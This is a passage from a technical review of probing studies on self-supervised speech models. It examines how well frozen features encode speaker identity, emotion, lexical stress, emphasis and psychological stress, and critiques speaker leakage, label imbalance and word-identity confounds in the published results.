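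The larger models identify almost every speaker. WavLM Large identified the speaker correctly in all 200 test clips and in 98.6 percent of 23,603 validation clips. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) also found that self-supervised features identify speakers significantly better than acoustic measurements do. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that a linear probe on speaker embeddings can predict gender with over 99.8 percent accuracy, while accent is harder to predict and age is hardest. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (2025) tested four versions of wav2vec 2.0 on children's speech. The models predicted age significantly better than MFCCs did, but the gain for gender depended on the model. Early layers worked best for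 both.

Speaker accuracy usually declines towards the top of the network, but in some of the large and extra-large models it rises again in the last layers. Chiu and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual view that the top layers suppress speaker identity, but they don't explain it. The rise could partly come from the probes, which trained for a single pass through the data with a fixed learning rate. Such a probe learns faster from layers with larger outputs, and output size can change abruptly at the end of a network. Smaller models also keep a good deal of speaker information at the top. In *S-JEPA*, Ioannides and colleagues used a linear probe on the final layer alone and identified the speaker of an audiobook clip 99.1 percent of the time with HuBERT Base and 91.1 percent with WavLM Base.

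### What 90 percent on emotion means in this corpus

Always answering "neutral" scores above 80 percent across the corpus, so most of the 89.0 to 95.5 percent accuracy on eight emotions comes from the label mix. That accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with the 70 to 80 percent that probes reach on acted sentences. Ji and colleagues count 42,909 clips, or 18 percent, from five collections of emotional speech, while Chiu and colleagues put the share at 16 percent. The rest come from two collections of read speech, LibriTTS and VCTK.

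The 200 test clips could have a different mix, because Ji and colleagues drew them at random and neither paper reports how many are neutral. A random draw would contain about 36 clips from the emotional collections on average, and 26 to 47 would be unsurprising. The score for always guessing "neutral" could therefore be anywhere from 76 to 87 percent.

Suppose there were 36 emotional clips. The weakest model, at 89.0 percent accuracy, made 22 errors. If all of them were on emotional clips, its probe recognised only 14 of the 36. The best model, wav2vec 2.0 Large, made nine errors, so its probe recognised at least 27. These are worst cases, but they show that a probe can have high overall accuracy and still miss most emotional clips. Averaging accuracy equally over the eight emotions would have removed this uncertainty.

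With 200 test clips, an accuracy near 90 percent has a standard error of about two points. The larger models' advantage is still probably real, since it also appears on the validation clips, where they scored 94.1 to 95.6 percent and the smaller models scored 91.4 to 92.8 percent.

The probe could also separate neutral from emotional clips without using emotion. The neutral clips come almost entirely from two collections, LibriTTS and VCTK, and the emotional clips from five others, each with its own microphones, rooms and speakers. A probe that recognises the collection can label nearly all the clips from those two correctly. Recognising the speaker works equally well, because their speakers have only neutral clips. Chiu and colleagues split the clips at random, so the same people appear in training and validation.

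Results from the speaker-verification networks support this suspicion. These networks are trained to give every recording of a person a similar vector, whatever the person's mood, yet probes on them scored 84.5 to 93.0 percent on emotion. The best of them, CAM++, reached 94.4 percent on the validation clips, more than any of the six smaller self-supervised models. Chiu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models capture prosody and paralinguistic traits better than speaker embeddings do. The wide gaps on pitch, tempo and energy support that conclusion, but the evidence on emotion is weak. Speaker embeddings may retain some information about emotion, so the comparison doesn't prove that the probes relied on voices or recording conditions.

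The layer curves are also hard to reconcile with earlier results. Chiu and colleagues found that emotion accuracy barely changed from the first layer to the last, and inferred that the information is spread almost evenly through the network. But on RAVDESS, the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 Base fell steeply towards the last layer. One would expect a nearly flat curve if most of the score came from the common label and from recording cues that every layer preserves. To test emotion with this corpus, one could use only the five emotional collections, include neutral clips recorded in the same studios, and keep the test speakers out of training.

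### The audit of shared and held-out speakers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested how much it matters whether the test speakers also appear in training. They took seven emotion-recognition systems from five published papers and tested each one twice, keeping each system's architecture and training recipe the same. They first split the clips at random, so that the same speakers appeared in training and test. They then split them so that no test speaker appeared in training or validation.

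Only one of the seven systems uses a self-supervised model. That system, from *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (2021) by Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, feeds a learned mixture of the layers of frozen wav2vec 2.0 Base into a small network. The other six were trained from scratch on spectrograms or acoustic measurements. The corpora were RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, which has four speakers and seven emotions. Each cell below gives the accuracy when the training and test sets share speakers, then the accuracy on new speakers.

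| System | Altered copies of clips in training? | RAVDESS (24 speakers) | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | SAVEE (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 Base | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Transformer on spectrograms | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer (convolutions and transformer) | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
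| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Same, with LSTM layers | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Same, with GRU layers | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

Every system scored lower on new speakers, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. EmoFormer also lost 31 points on a fourth corpus with 107 speakers, so the problem isn't limited to corpora with very few speakers. The convolutional network scored 25.0 percent on SAVEE, not far above the 14.3 percent expected from guessing.

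The probe on wav2vec 2.0 held up best. Its 70.8 percent accuracy on RAVDESS nearly matches the 70.6 percent that Li and colleagues obtained in 2022 with a different probe, also on new speakers. The audit therefore supports the basic finding that frozen wav2vec 2.0 features reveal acted emotion, but a random split would have added about 14 points to the accuracy. The result for new speakers is also rough, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across groups of test speakers.

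### Why familiar speakers help

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers, not emotions. They argue that these corpora confound the two because each actor performs every emotion. But that design separates speaker from emotion. No emotion accounts for more than eight of a RAVDESS actor's 60 speech clips, so a classifier that identified the actor perfectly but nothing else could reach at most 13.3 percent accuracy.

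Knowing the speaker can still help a classifier interpret the rest of the sound. Let *E* be the emotion, *S* the speaker and *X* an acoustic property such as loudness. In a balanced corpus, the speaker alone says nothing about the emotion, so *I*(*E*; *S*) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(E; X \mid S) = I(E; X, S) \geq I(E; X)$$

Loudness is therefore at least as informative about emotion when the speaker is known. One actor's calm voice may be as loud as another's angry one, but a classifier that has learned both actors' habits can still tell which one is angry. Major and Chatterjee found that loudness in RAVDESS depended heavily on the actor. A classifier that learns these habits has learned something about emotion, but only as those actors express it.

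A random split also puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, since the RAVDESS actors recorded everything twice. With 80 percent of the clips in training, the other take of a test clip will be in the training set about four times in five. A system can then label the test clip correctly by finding the training clip that sounds most similar.

Data augmentation can make this much worse. Engineers often enlarge a small corpus by adding copies of each clip with noise, shifted pitch or altered speed. Some of the audited papers did this before splitting the data, so training included altered copies of the test clips. Baah-Mensah and Owusu mention this as a second cause, but their results suggest that it may be the main one. On RAVDESS, the four systems that used augmented copies lost 36 to 48 points and the three that didn't lost 14 to 22. The four also lost more on EMO-DB (29 to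 39 against 7 to 19) and SAVEE (55 to 63 against 22 to 31). The systems also differ in architecture, so this isn't proof. Rerunning the four systems on a random split, with only the training clips augmented, would separate the two causes.

Holding out speakers also leaves fewer voices to learn from. Baah-Mensah and Owusu write that three speakers remain for training on SAVEE, but their design reserves one for testing and one for validation, which leaves two. Some of the 26-point drop for wav2vec 2.0 on SAVEE probably reflects the difficulty of learning from two people what anger sounds like. The number of voices can't fully explain the drops, since the drop was smallest on EMO-DB, with eight training speakers, and larger on RAVDESS, with 19.

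Normalisation can leak test information more subtly. Researchers often subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute these statistics over the whole corpus, the test clips slightly influence the training data. Normalising each speaker separately has a larger effect. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer kept the test speakers out of training and got 75.7 percent on RAVDESS with a single normalisation for everyone, but 84.3 percent with separate normalisation for each speaker. Speaker normalisation needs several clips from each test speaker, though no labels. It works better on an acted corpus than it would in practice, because each actor's average covers every emotion about equally. If a customer had only ever called a helpline in anger, subtracting that person's average would remove most of the anger.

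The 84.3 percent is close to the 84.7 percent that Baah-Mensah and Owusu got with shared speakers, and they treat the match as support for their account. But the two figures come from different procedures, so the match may be a coincidence.

When each person has only one label, as in studies of depression, a model can predict the label just by recognizing a speaker it was trained on. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom had depression scores above the clinical threshold. The interviews were cut into segments to build two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One set contained no speech from the 38 test speakers. The other included 714 segments from those speakers, taken from parts of their interviews not used for testing. Because the two sets are the same size, the comparison avoids one weakness of the emotion audit.

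Yeh and colleagues found that a linear classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 features detected depression with 76.8 percent accuracy when some speakers appeared in both the training and test data. With no shared speakers, accuracy fell to 54.1 percent, although always answering "not depressed" would have been right for 70 percent of the participants. Fine-tuning the model widened the gap, to 97.7 against 58.7 percent. The frozen features also identified which of the 38 speakers was talking 95.9 percent of the time, so a classifier can label a familiar speaker correctly just by recognising the voice. Adversarial training, which penalises the model for features that reveal the speaker, cut the fine-tuned model's speaker identification from 91.0 to 67.3 percent, but raised its depression accuracy on new speakers only to 62.4 percent.

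Conversational emotion corpora probably fall between these two cases. A podcast host may sound cheerful in most episodes but sad in some, so the host's voice partly predicts the emotion label.

### Recording sessions

Using different speakers for training and testing doesn't remove every trace of the recording. Ioannides and colleagues averaged the final layer's vectors over each LibriSpeech clip and trained linear probes to tell which chapter it came from. The accuracy was 93.2 percent for S-JEPA, 88.2 percent for HuBERT Base and 59.5 percent for WavLM Base. Many LibriSpeech volunteers read several chapters, so knowing the voice may not be enough to identify the chapter.

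Ioannides and colleagues attribute the result to subtle differences in prosody and recording conditions. These cues are plausible, since a volunteer may sit closer to the microphone one evening or have a cold the next. But the words could help too, because the random split puts clips from the same chapter in both training and test. A chapter mentions the same characters and places repeatedly, and these features encode words well.

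A probe can exploit any cue that clips from one session have in common if those clips also share a label. In IEMOCAP, the clips of one improvised scene share a mood as well as the actors, the room and the microphone positions. Holding out whole sessions avoids this problem. That isn't enough for MuSE, where each student recorded once during exams and once afterwards, so the label always matches the recording period. If the equipment or the room changed between the two periods, a probe could use that difference even for students who weren't in its training data.

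### Speaker and phonetic information in separate directions

Chiu and colleagues identified speakers from wav2vec 2.0 Base with 87.0 percent accuracy, and Yeh and colleagues got higher accuracy with fewer speakers. These results contradict Baah-Mensah and Owusu's suggestion that wav2vec 2.0 did best in their audit because pretraining had removed most of the speaker's voice. More likely, the speaker information is present but arranged so that a probe can ignore it.

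In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) tested this idea on CPC and APC, two older kinds of self-supervised model that predict upcoming frames from past ones. They averaged all of a speaker's vectors to get one point per speaker, and did the same for each phone (speech sound). They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the speaker points differ most, and those along which the phone points differ most. If the two sets of directions are orthogonal (at right angles), moving from one voice to another leaves the phonetic part of a vector unchanged.

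In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 to their closest phone directions, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. This low value is unremarkable by itself, because randomly chosen directions in a 512-dimensional space would give about 0.11. But the two sets overlap in untrained networks, so training must have separated them.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater then removed the speaker directions. For a vector *z* and a speaker direction *v* of length 1, the operation is

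$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

which deletes the part of *z* that lies along *v*. After they had done this for all 40 speakers' directions, the error rate of a linear speaker probe rose from 0.45 to 82.3 percent, while the error for phones barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.4 percent. Some speaker information remained, since guessing among 40 speakers would give an error of 97.5 percent. When they learned the directions from 251 other people, the speaker error rose only to 65.5 percent.

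In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, two versions of WavLM and data2vec. They removed the speaker directions one at a time and measured how much of the variation between phones remained. The amount was high in all the trained models, but it was also fairly high in the last layers of an untrained HuBERT, so the architecture may account for part of the effect. Linear probes read phones more accurately from layers where speaker and phonetic information were more orthogonal.

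In the same study, speaker accuracy in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec fell below that of untrained networks. This conflicts with the results of Chiu and colleagues, whose speaker probes on wav2vec 2.0 Base did best at layer 9. Mohamed and colleagues refer to both models by names ending in "base-960h", which are also the names of public versions fine-tuned on transcripts. If they used those versions, fine-tuning could explain the loss of speaker information.

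Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested whether a small subspace of HuBERT's features holds all the information about a property. They compared five ways of finding such a subspace and evaluated each on held-out data. Several found one that held the phone information and was separate from speaker information. None found a compact subspace that captured speaker identity for people outside the data used to estimate it. The speaker directions may be separate from the phone directions, but there seem to be many of them, with each new voice using some that earlier voices didn't. Removing speaker information from features is therefore only ever approximate.

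None of these studies measured emotion. Unlike phonemes, emotion often lasts for a whole clip, as the speaker's identity does. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, split the features from layer 6 of WavLM Large into a part that changes over time and a part that stays fixed for each speaker. Their results give some idea of where emotion's acoustic cues might lie. Loudness was strongest in the changing part, where one dimension accounted for 72 percent of its frame-to-frame variance. Average pitch and gender were closely tied to the main dimension of the speaker part, while pitch movement within an utterance appeared in the changing part.

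Editing the features and turning them back into sound confirmed the link. Shifting the main speaker dimension moved the average pitch between about 100 and 250 hertz and changed whether the voice sounded male or female. Shifting a dimension in the changing part moved pitch over a similar range without changing the apparent gender.

This suggests that a probe can detect an angry rise in loudness largely independently of the speaker, but a generally raised pitch is harder to separate from a naturally high voice. If so, removing the speaker directions would also remove some of the emotion information. One could check this on RAVDESS by averaging the vectors for each emotion, as Liu, Tang and Goldwater did for phones, and measuring how much the emotion directions overlap with the speaker directions.

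## Do speech models encode stress, and in which sense?

Probes can read lexical stress and emphasis from frozen features fairly well, but there is much less evidence on psychological stress. Lexical stress is part of the word rather than paralinguistic, so a probe that recognises the word may not need the delivery at all. Emphasis and psychological stress depend on the delivery, although many labels for psychological stress measure something else.

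### Lexical stress

In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024), de la Fuente and Jurafsky trained linear probes on 7.5 hours of Switchboard, a corpus of American telephone conversations. ("Suprasegmentals" are properties such as stress and tone that extend over a syllable or more, and "SSL" stands for self-supervised learning.) They fitted a separate logistic regression to each layer of HuBERT, WavLM and the base version of wav2vec 2.0. Each probe classified single frames, and each frame had the label of its syllable. They trained the probes on 80 percent of the speakers and tested them on the rest.

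The stress probe had to distinguish syllables with a word's main stress from all others. One-syllable words were included, so about 70 percent of the syllables were stressed. The scores are therefore F1 for unstressed syllables, and a probe that labeled every syllable unstressed would score about 0.47. Other probes predicted pitch accents, which are pitch movements that make a word stand out in its phrase, and the pitch of each frame in hertz.

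With wav2vec 2.0, the stress probe did best at layer 8 and the accent probe at layer 9, just after the pitch probe did worst at layer 7. The pitch probe also dropped sharply at layer 11, but that may be a quirk of this particular model. From this pattern, de la Fuente and Jurafsky infer that the probes detect abstract categories and not simple acoustic features. The result suggests that the stress and accent probes don't improve because of better pitch tracking. But stressed syllables also tend to be longer and louder, and the study has no probes for duration or loudness.

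The probes could also be recognising words rather than stress. Telephone conversations repeat the same common words, and "the" and "of" are nearly always unstressed, while "money" always has its stress on the first syllable. The features carry a good deal of information about which word someone is saying, so a probe could learn that frames from "the" are unstressed. It would still be right on held-out speakers, because they say "the" too. A high score would then show only that the features identify common words. De la Fuente and Jurafsky didn't control for word identity, and they suggest doing so in future work.

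Their results on ASR fine-tuning make this explanation more plausible. After further training on 100 hours of transcribed speech, the stress scores of wav2vec 2.0 rose, mostly in the last four layers, and their peak moved from layer 8 to layer 9. The accent scores rose less, and their peak did not move. English spelling doesn't mark stress, so learning to transcribe can't teach it directly. De la Fuente and Jurafsky suggest that stress scores probably rose because the fine-tuned model encodes more about which word it is processing. Pitch accent depends less on the word, since a speaker may accent "money" in one sentence and not in the next.

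They also compared the English model with a wav2vec 2.0 of the same size trained on Mandarin. The two did about equally well at layer 0. In the transformer layers, the English model improved more on English stress and accent, and the Mandarin model improved more on Mandarin tone. Training on a language therefore helps, but the English model may have learned how English speakers use loudness and length, or just learned English words.

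Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (*Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, 2025) probed the multilingual model XLS-R with short sentences that volunteers read aloud in five languages. They used only two-syllable words and averaged the frames of each vowel. For Dutch, English and German, they looked up the stressed syllable in a lexical database. For Polish and Hungarian, they used a rule that stresses the first syllable of every two-syllable word. Of the five depths they tested, the probes did best at layer 17 of 24 in every language.

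In the Polish and Hungarian words, the stressed syllable is always the first, so a probe that can tell the beginning of a word from its end gets every label right, whether or not the stress is audible. This could explain why the probe on layer 17 did about as well in these languages as in English, even though classifiers that used the vowel's duration, loudness, pitch and spectrum did poorly in both. Bentum and colleagues acknowledge that word boundaries could be a confound here.

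Position also helps in the other three languages. In English, for example, 82 percent of the words are stressed on the first syllable. Bentum and colleagues score their probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. Always calling the first syllable stressed would score 0.64 in English, 0.68 in German and 0.50 in Dutch. They report high accuracy but don't compare it with this baseline.

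Testing each probe on the other languages partly controls for word identity, since a probe trained on Hungarian can't have memorised English words. Scores fell substantially in these tests, and the gap was smallest at the deepest layer tested. The fall may come partly from lost word knowledge and partly from real differences in how the languages mark stress, as duration was a good cue in Dutch and a poor one in Hungarian.

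### A stress task that a dictionary can solve

Dynamic-SUPERB is a benchmark in which speech models follow written instructions about a recording. One of its tasks, MIR-SD, plays a single English word and asks which syllable is stressed. The answer is two for "pneumonia" and three for "undesirable". Users of the benchmark list this task as paralinguistic, but recognising the word is nearly enough to answer, because a dictionary shows which syllable is stressed.

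In a sample of 100 recordings from the task, the labels put the stress on the first syllable for 43 words, the second for 37, the third for 16, the fourth for 3 and the fifth for 1. A few labels disagree with the dictionary. "Imperialist" is labeled as stressed on the first syllable, but the dictionary gives the second, and "radiator" is labeled as stressed on the third, but the dictionary gives the first. These may be annotation mistakes, or the speakers may have stressed the wrong syllable. In that case, only these clips test whether a model picks up the delivery, because a model that relied on the dictionary would get them wrong.

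Suppose a researcher trains a probe for this task on HuBERT features from 20 people who each record the same 500 words. If she holds out four speakers, the training data still contains every test word 16 times, so the probe can learn that vectors for "pneumonia" go with stress on the second syllable. Atmaja and Sasou found a similar effect with emotional sentences, where accuracy for new speakers fell by 16 points when the sentences were also new.

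If she holds out 100 words instead, "pneumonia" occurs only in the test set, so the probe can't recall its label. But it could still use regular patterns in English stress. In "stimulation", "graduation" and "defamation" the stress falls just before "-tion", and in "flexibility" and "credibility" just before "-ity", which puts it on the third syllable in all five words. A probe that detects the ending and the number of syllables would often be right about a word that wasn't in its training data. The best test compares recordings of the same word with different stress, such as "record" as a noun and as a verb, or a word said by language learners who misplace the stress and by speakers who don't.

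Splitting the data by word doesn't fix the benchmark, because the models it tests often include a language model that may know the stress of most English words from text. A researcher could check this by replacing the recording with the written word. If the score hardly changes, the task measures knowledge of vocabulary.

### Emphasis

Emphasis is different because the word doesn't determine it. *EmphAssess* gives the example "I never said he stole my bag", whose implication changes when the emphasis moves from "he" to "stole". Emphasis therefore belongs to the delivery, even though speakers use it for a linguistic purpose.

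De Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues (2023) built the *EmphAssess* benchmark from 299 sentences, making at least two versions of each with emphasis on different words. Four synthetic voices each spoke all 913 versions, for a total of 3,652 clips. A classifier given only the transcript couldn't tell the versions of a sentence apart.

De Seyssel and colleagues also built an emphasis classifier from XLS-R, trained on about two hours of natural speech from six people. It labels each frame, and a word counts as emphasised if more than half of its frames do. Its word-level F1 was 93.5 percent on the synthetic clips and 78.4 percent on natural speech from two new speakers. The second figure doesn't match the reported precision (56.9) and recall (76.9), which give an F1 of about 65. It is unclear whether this classifier is a probe, because they describe it as fine-tuned but say in their conclusion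 that it worked without retraining the encoder and that the original features were adequate.

The classifier detected the synthetic emphasis better than people did. In a subset of the clips, expert annotators marked only half of the emphasised English words, though 86 percent of the words they marked were correct. Emphasis is often hard to notice without context. The synthesiser may also produce small, regular cues that a classifier can learn and a listener misses, so scores on synthetic speech are probably higher than they would be on natural speech.

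Even a coarse version of HuBERT's features keeps some emphasis. De Seyssel and colleagues converted each clip into units drawn from only 100 HuBERT clusters, turned the units back into sound and ran their classifier on it. The F1 was 42 percent, against 89 percent for the original clips. A floor of 18 percent is more realistic than the 0 they treat as chance. SeamlessM4T, a translation model they didn't expect to preserve any prosody, scored 18 percent, probably because some of its output had emphasis in the right place by accident.

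### Subtracting the neutral word

In *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations* (2025), Cassini, Hain and Ragni used the *EmphAssess* clips to compare each emphasised word with a neutral version of itself. For a given layer, they averaged all the frames of a word into one vector. They then formed 3,732 pairs in which the same synthetic voice speaks the same word in the same sentence, once without emphasis (vector *a*) and once with it (vector *b*). The residual is the difference:

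$$r = b - a$$

The idea is that whatever the two versions share should cancel. Suppose a vector were simply the sum of a part for the word, *g*(*w*), a part for the voice, *v*(*s*), and, if the word is emphasised, a fixed vector *e*. Then

$$r = [g(w) + v(s) + e] - [g(w) + v(s)] = e$$

and every pair would have the same residual, with no trace of the word. If emphasis changes "politician" in a different way from "never", the residual will still carry information about the word.

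To test this, they used a linear regression to predict how much longer the emphasised version was, as a fraction of the neutral duration. They also used a logistic regression, trained on 2,985 pairs and tested on 747, to identify the word among 546 possibilities. Both regressions used the principal components of the vectors, added step by step. The scores below, from layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0, are areas under the resulting curves, roughly the average score over all numbers of components.

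| Vectors given to the probe | Change in duration (area under the R² curve) | Word identity (area under the accuracy curve) | Components that cover 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word, *a* | 0.60 | 0.66 | 308 |
| Emphasised word, *b* | 0.56 | 0.65 | 273 |
| *a* and *b* side by side | 0.66 | 0.66 | 473 |
| Residual, *r* | 0.71 | 0.26 | 402 |

The residual predicts the change in duration best, at 0.71, but the neutral word alone reaches 0.60 even though it contains no emphasis. This is probably because the neutral vector encodes the word's identity and duration. Short words can stretch by a larger fraction, and the four voices may well stretch the same word by similar amounts. With a random split, the same word often occurs in both training and test. So only the improvement from 0.60 to 0.71 is clear evidence about emphasis itself.

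The "neutral" words in *EmphAssess* aren't entirely neutral either, because each comes from a sentence that emphasises another word. Speakers of many languages reduce the words that follow an emphasised one. If the synthetic voices do this too, part of the residual arises because *a* is shortened, not because *b* is lengthened.

The word can still be read from the residual, though much less easily than from the original vectors. Cassini and colleagues describe the residual's word-identity score as "near-zero" and conclude that it has effectively lost its lexical content. But guessing at random among 546 words would be right 0.2 percent of the time, so an area of 0.26 is more than a hundred times better than chance. The accuracy with all the components is probably higher still, because the area includes the early part of the curve, where the probe has only a few components.

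The result also depends heavily on the model. The next table gives the best layer of each model for each test.

| Model | Change in duration, from *r* | Word identity, from *r* | Word identity, from *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned for ASR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| XLS-R | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned for ASR | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
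| HuBERT | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| HuBERT, fine-tuned for ASR | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| WavLM Base | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| WavLM Base, fine-tuned for ASR | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

In HuBERT, the residual keeps about three quarters of the word-identity score of the full vectors, so emphasis seems to move different words in different directions. Cassini and colleagues write that ASR fine-tuning makes residuals less entangled with word identity, but the residuals' word-identity score rises from 0.26 to 0.74 in XLS-R and also rises in wav2vec 2.0. It hardly changes in HuBERT and WavLM. Fine-tuning makes the change in duration easier to predict in all four models, so training on transcripts doesn't seem to erase emphasis.

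They also claim that emphasis occupies a low-dimensional part of the space. But at layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0, the residuals need 402 components to cover 95 percent of their variance, more than either the neutral or the emphasised words need alone. If emphasis were one fixed shift, a single component would cover nearly all of the variance.

The basic finding that emphasis is encoded still holds. The word, voice and sentence are the same in each pair, so the residual's link to duration must come largely from how the word is spoken. It is unclear whether the model has one general code for emphasis or many word-specific ones. Cassini and colleagues could check this by training the regression on the residuals of some words and testing it on others. They could also subtract one neutral version of a word from another, to see how much word identity remains when there is no emphasis to encode.

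The experiment uses only synthetic speech, which Cassini and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Human recordings with a similar design exist, such as *StressTest* (2025), which has 101 texts with at least two emphasis patterns each. For now, the accent probes on Switchboard give some evidence from natural conversation, but content words are accented more often than words like "of", so those probes can also rely on word identity. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Sentence Stress Detection using Whisper-based Speech Models*, also found that the embeddings of stressed and unstressed words separate clearly, though Whisper isn't self-supervised.

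### Psychological stress

Psychological stress can change the voice even when the words are fixed. *Acoustic speech features in social comparison* recorded people reading aloud after they had worked on a hard task and received either neutral or negative feedback. Self-reports and heart responses confirmed that the negative feedback had an effect. After negative feedback, pitch rose, the voice became less noisy, and shimmer fell. Pitch is easy to read from frozen features, but shimmer may not be, since Li and colleagues found almost no trace of it in individual frames of wav2vec 2.0.

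Probing for stress requires a label, but stress has no agreed true value, unlike the emphasis in a synthetic clip. Researchers can take the label from the situation, the person's own rating, a physiological measurement, or an emotion label that stands in for stress, and each choice has its own confounds.

The closest thing to a standard linear probe comes from *StressID* (Chaptoukaev, Strizhkova and colleagues, 2023), a dataset with 385 speech clips from 55 people who each did seven one-minute tasks. After each task, participants rated their stress from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counted as stressed. The probe was one linear layer on averaged features from a frozen speech model. The paper calls the model wav2vec 2.0, but the feature vectors have 513 dimensions instead of the 768 in wav2vec 2.0 Base, and the supplement cites the older wav2vec. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 66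 percent, against 60 percent for the best classifier on hand-crafted audio features.

That is a modest gain over the 50 percent that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. The weighted F1 score of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because about 70 percent of the talking tasks are labelled "stressed", and always giving that answer would already score about 0.58.

The words could explain some of the remaining gain. In separate tasks, participants counted backwards from 1,011 in sevens, described their strengths and weaknesses, and named the colours of printed words. A few words are enough to reveal the task, and the tasks weren't equally stressful. About 30 percent of participants rated counting in sevens the worst, and 20 percent chose talking about themselves. A probe that recognised the numbers could therefore predict stress from the task. Chaptoukaev and colleagues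 report no text-only baseline, which would show how much of the gain the words explain.

It is also unclear whether the probe's training data included the test speakers. The main paper describes splitting the tasks at random, with 80 percent for training, which would put the same people in the training and test sets. The supplement describes splitting by person, with 90 percent for training. If the tasks were split at random, familiar voices could have raised the score.

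Other researchers label stress by the speaker's situation. *Speaker Embeddings as Individuality Proxy for Voice Stress Detection* (Wu, Scheidwasser-Clow and colleagues, 2023) combined five corpora with 111 speakers and nine languages. The probe predicted whether someone was doing a demanding mental or physical task while speaking. Its frozen features came from a version of BYOL-S, a self-supervised model that learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same sound. This version also learned to predict hand-crafted acoustic measurements, so its training wasn't purely self-supervised.

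With test speakers kept out of training, a small probe on self-supervised features reached an average recall of 75.0 percent on full recordings and 70.4 percent on five-second pieces. ECAPA speaker embeddings alone reached 63.2 percent on full recordings and 75.7 percent on the pieces. Wu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings contain paralinguistic cues as well as identity. However, the comparison on five-second pieces favours ECAPA, because each piece's speaker embedding came from the whole recording, while its self-supervised features came from five seconds of sound. The corpora also differ in language and recording conditions, so if some contain more loaded speech than others, a classifier could gain by recognising the corpus.

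Lall and Liu (2025), in *Dynamic Stress Detection*, derived most of their training labels from emotions. They describe each emotion by whether its valence, arousal and dominance are high (1) or low (0), and define stress as (0, 1, 0), which means negative, excited and weak. Fear has exactly the same code. Anger and disgust differ from it in one position, sadness also in one, and happiness in two. For each ten-second window they add up the differences over the current and earlier windows, with less weight on older ones:

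$$\theta = \sum_{t'=t-n}^{t} e^{-\lambda (t-t')} D_{t'}$$

Here *D* is the number of positions in which a window's emotion differs from stress, *n* is the number of earlier windows and λ sets how fast their influence fades. If θ is below a threshold, the window gets the label "stressed". With λ = 0.8, a window of frightened speech has θ = 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 after a window of angry speech and 0.90 after a window of happy speech.

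Much of the training speech came from actors in RAVDESS, CREMA-D and SAVEE. Lall and Liu joined clips in which one actor says the same sentence in different emotions, so in this part of the data the words couldn't reveal the label. But a classifier trained this way learns to detect acted fear and similar emotions, which may be a poor substitute for stress. *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, which induced stress in several ways, reports that negative feeling alone doesn't show in the voice.

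They then trained sequence models on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 features and tested them on three datasets. In MuSE, students' recordings are labeled by whether they were made before or after exams. StressID uses the participants' ratings. They collected the third dataset from ten maritime professionals in simulated emergencies and estimated stress levels from brain activity.

| Features and history | MuSE | StressID | Maritime simulator |
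|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, no earlier windows | 54 | 47 | 61 |
| HuBERT, best number of earlier windows | 83 | 78 | 81 |
| MFCCs, same number of earlier windows | 76 | 71 | 79 |

The figures are accuracies in percent for a transformer classifier. Without earlier windows, the scores on MuSE and StressID are close to chance. Lall and Liu take the improvement with history as a sign that stress builds up over time. Removing the history also changed the training labels, so the low scores don't show that HuBERT's features lack stress information. On MuSE, labels derived from the current emotion alone matched the true stress label only 54.3 percent of the time. With four earlier windows, they matched 91.4 percent of the time, but Lall and Liu chose those settings on MuSE, one of the corpora they tested on.

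HuBERT beats MFCCs by 7 points on two of the datasets and by 2 on the third, so a simple spectral description is enough to get most of HuBERT's performance. Lall and Liu don't say whether the MuSE test speakers also appear in training.

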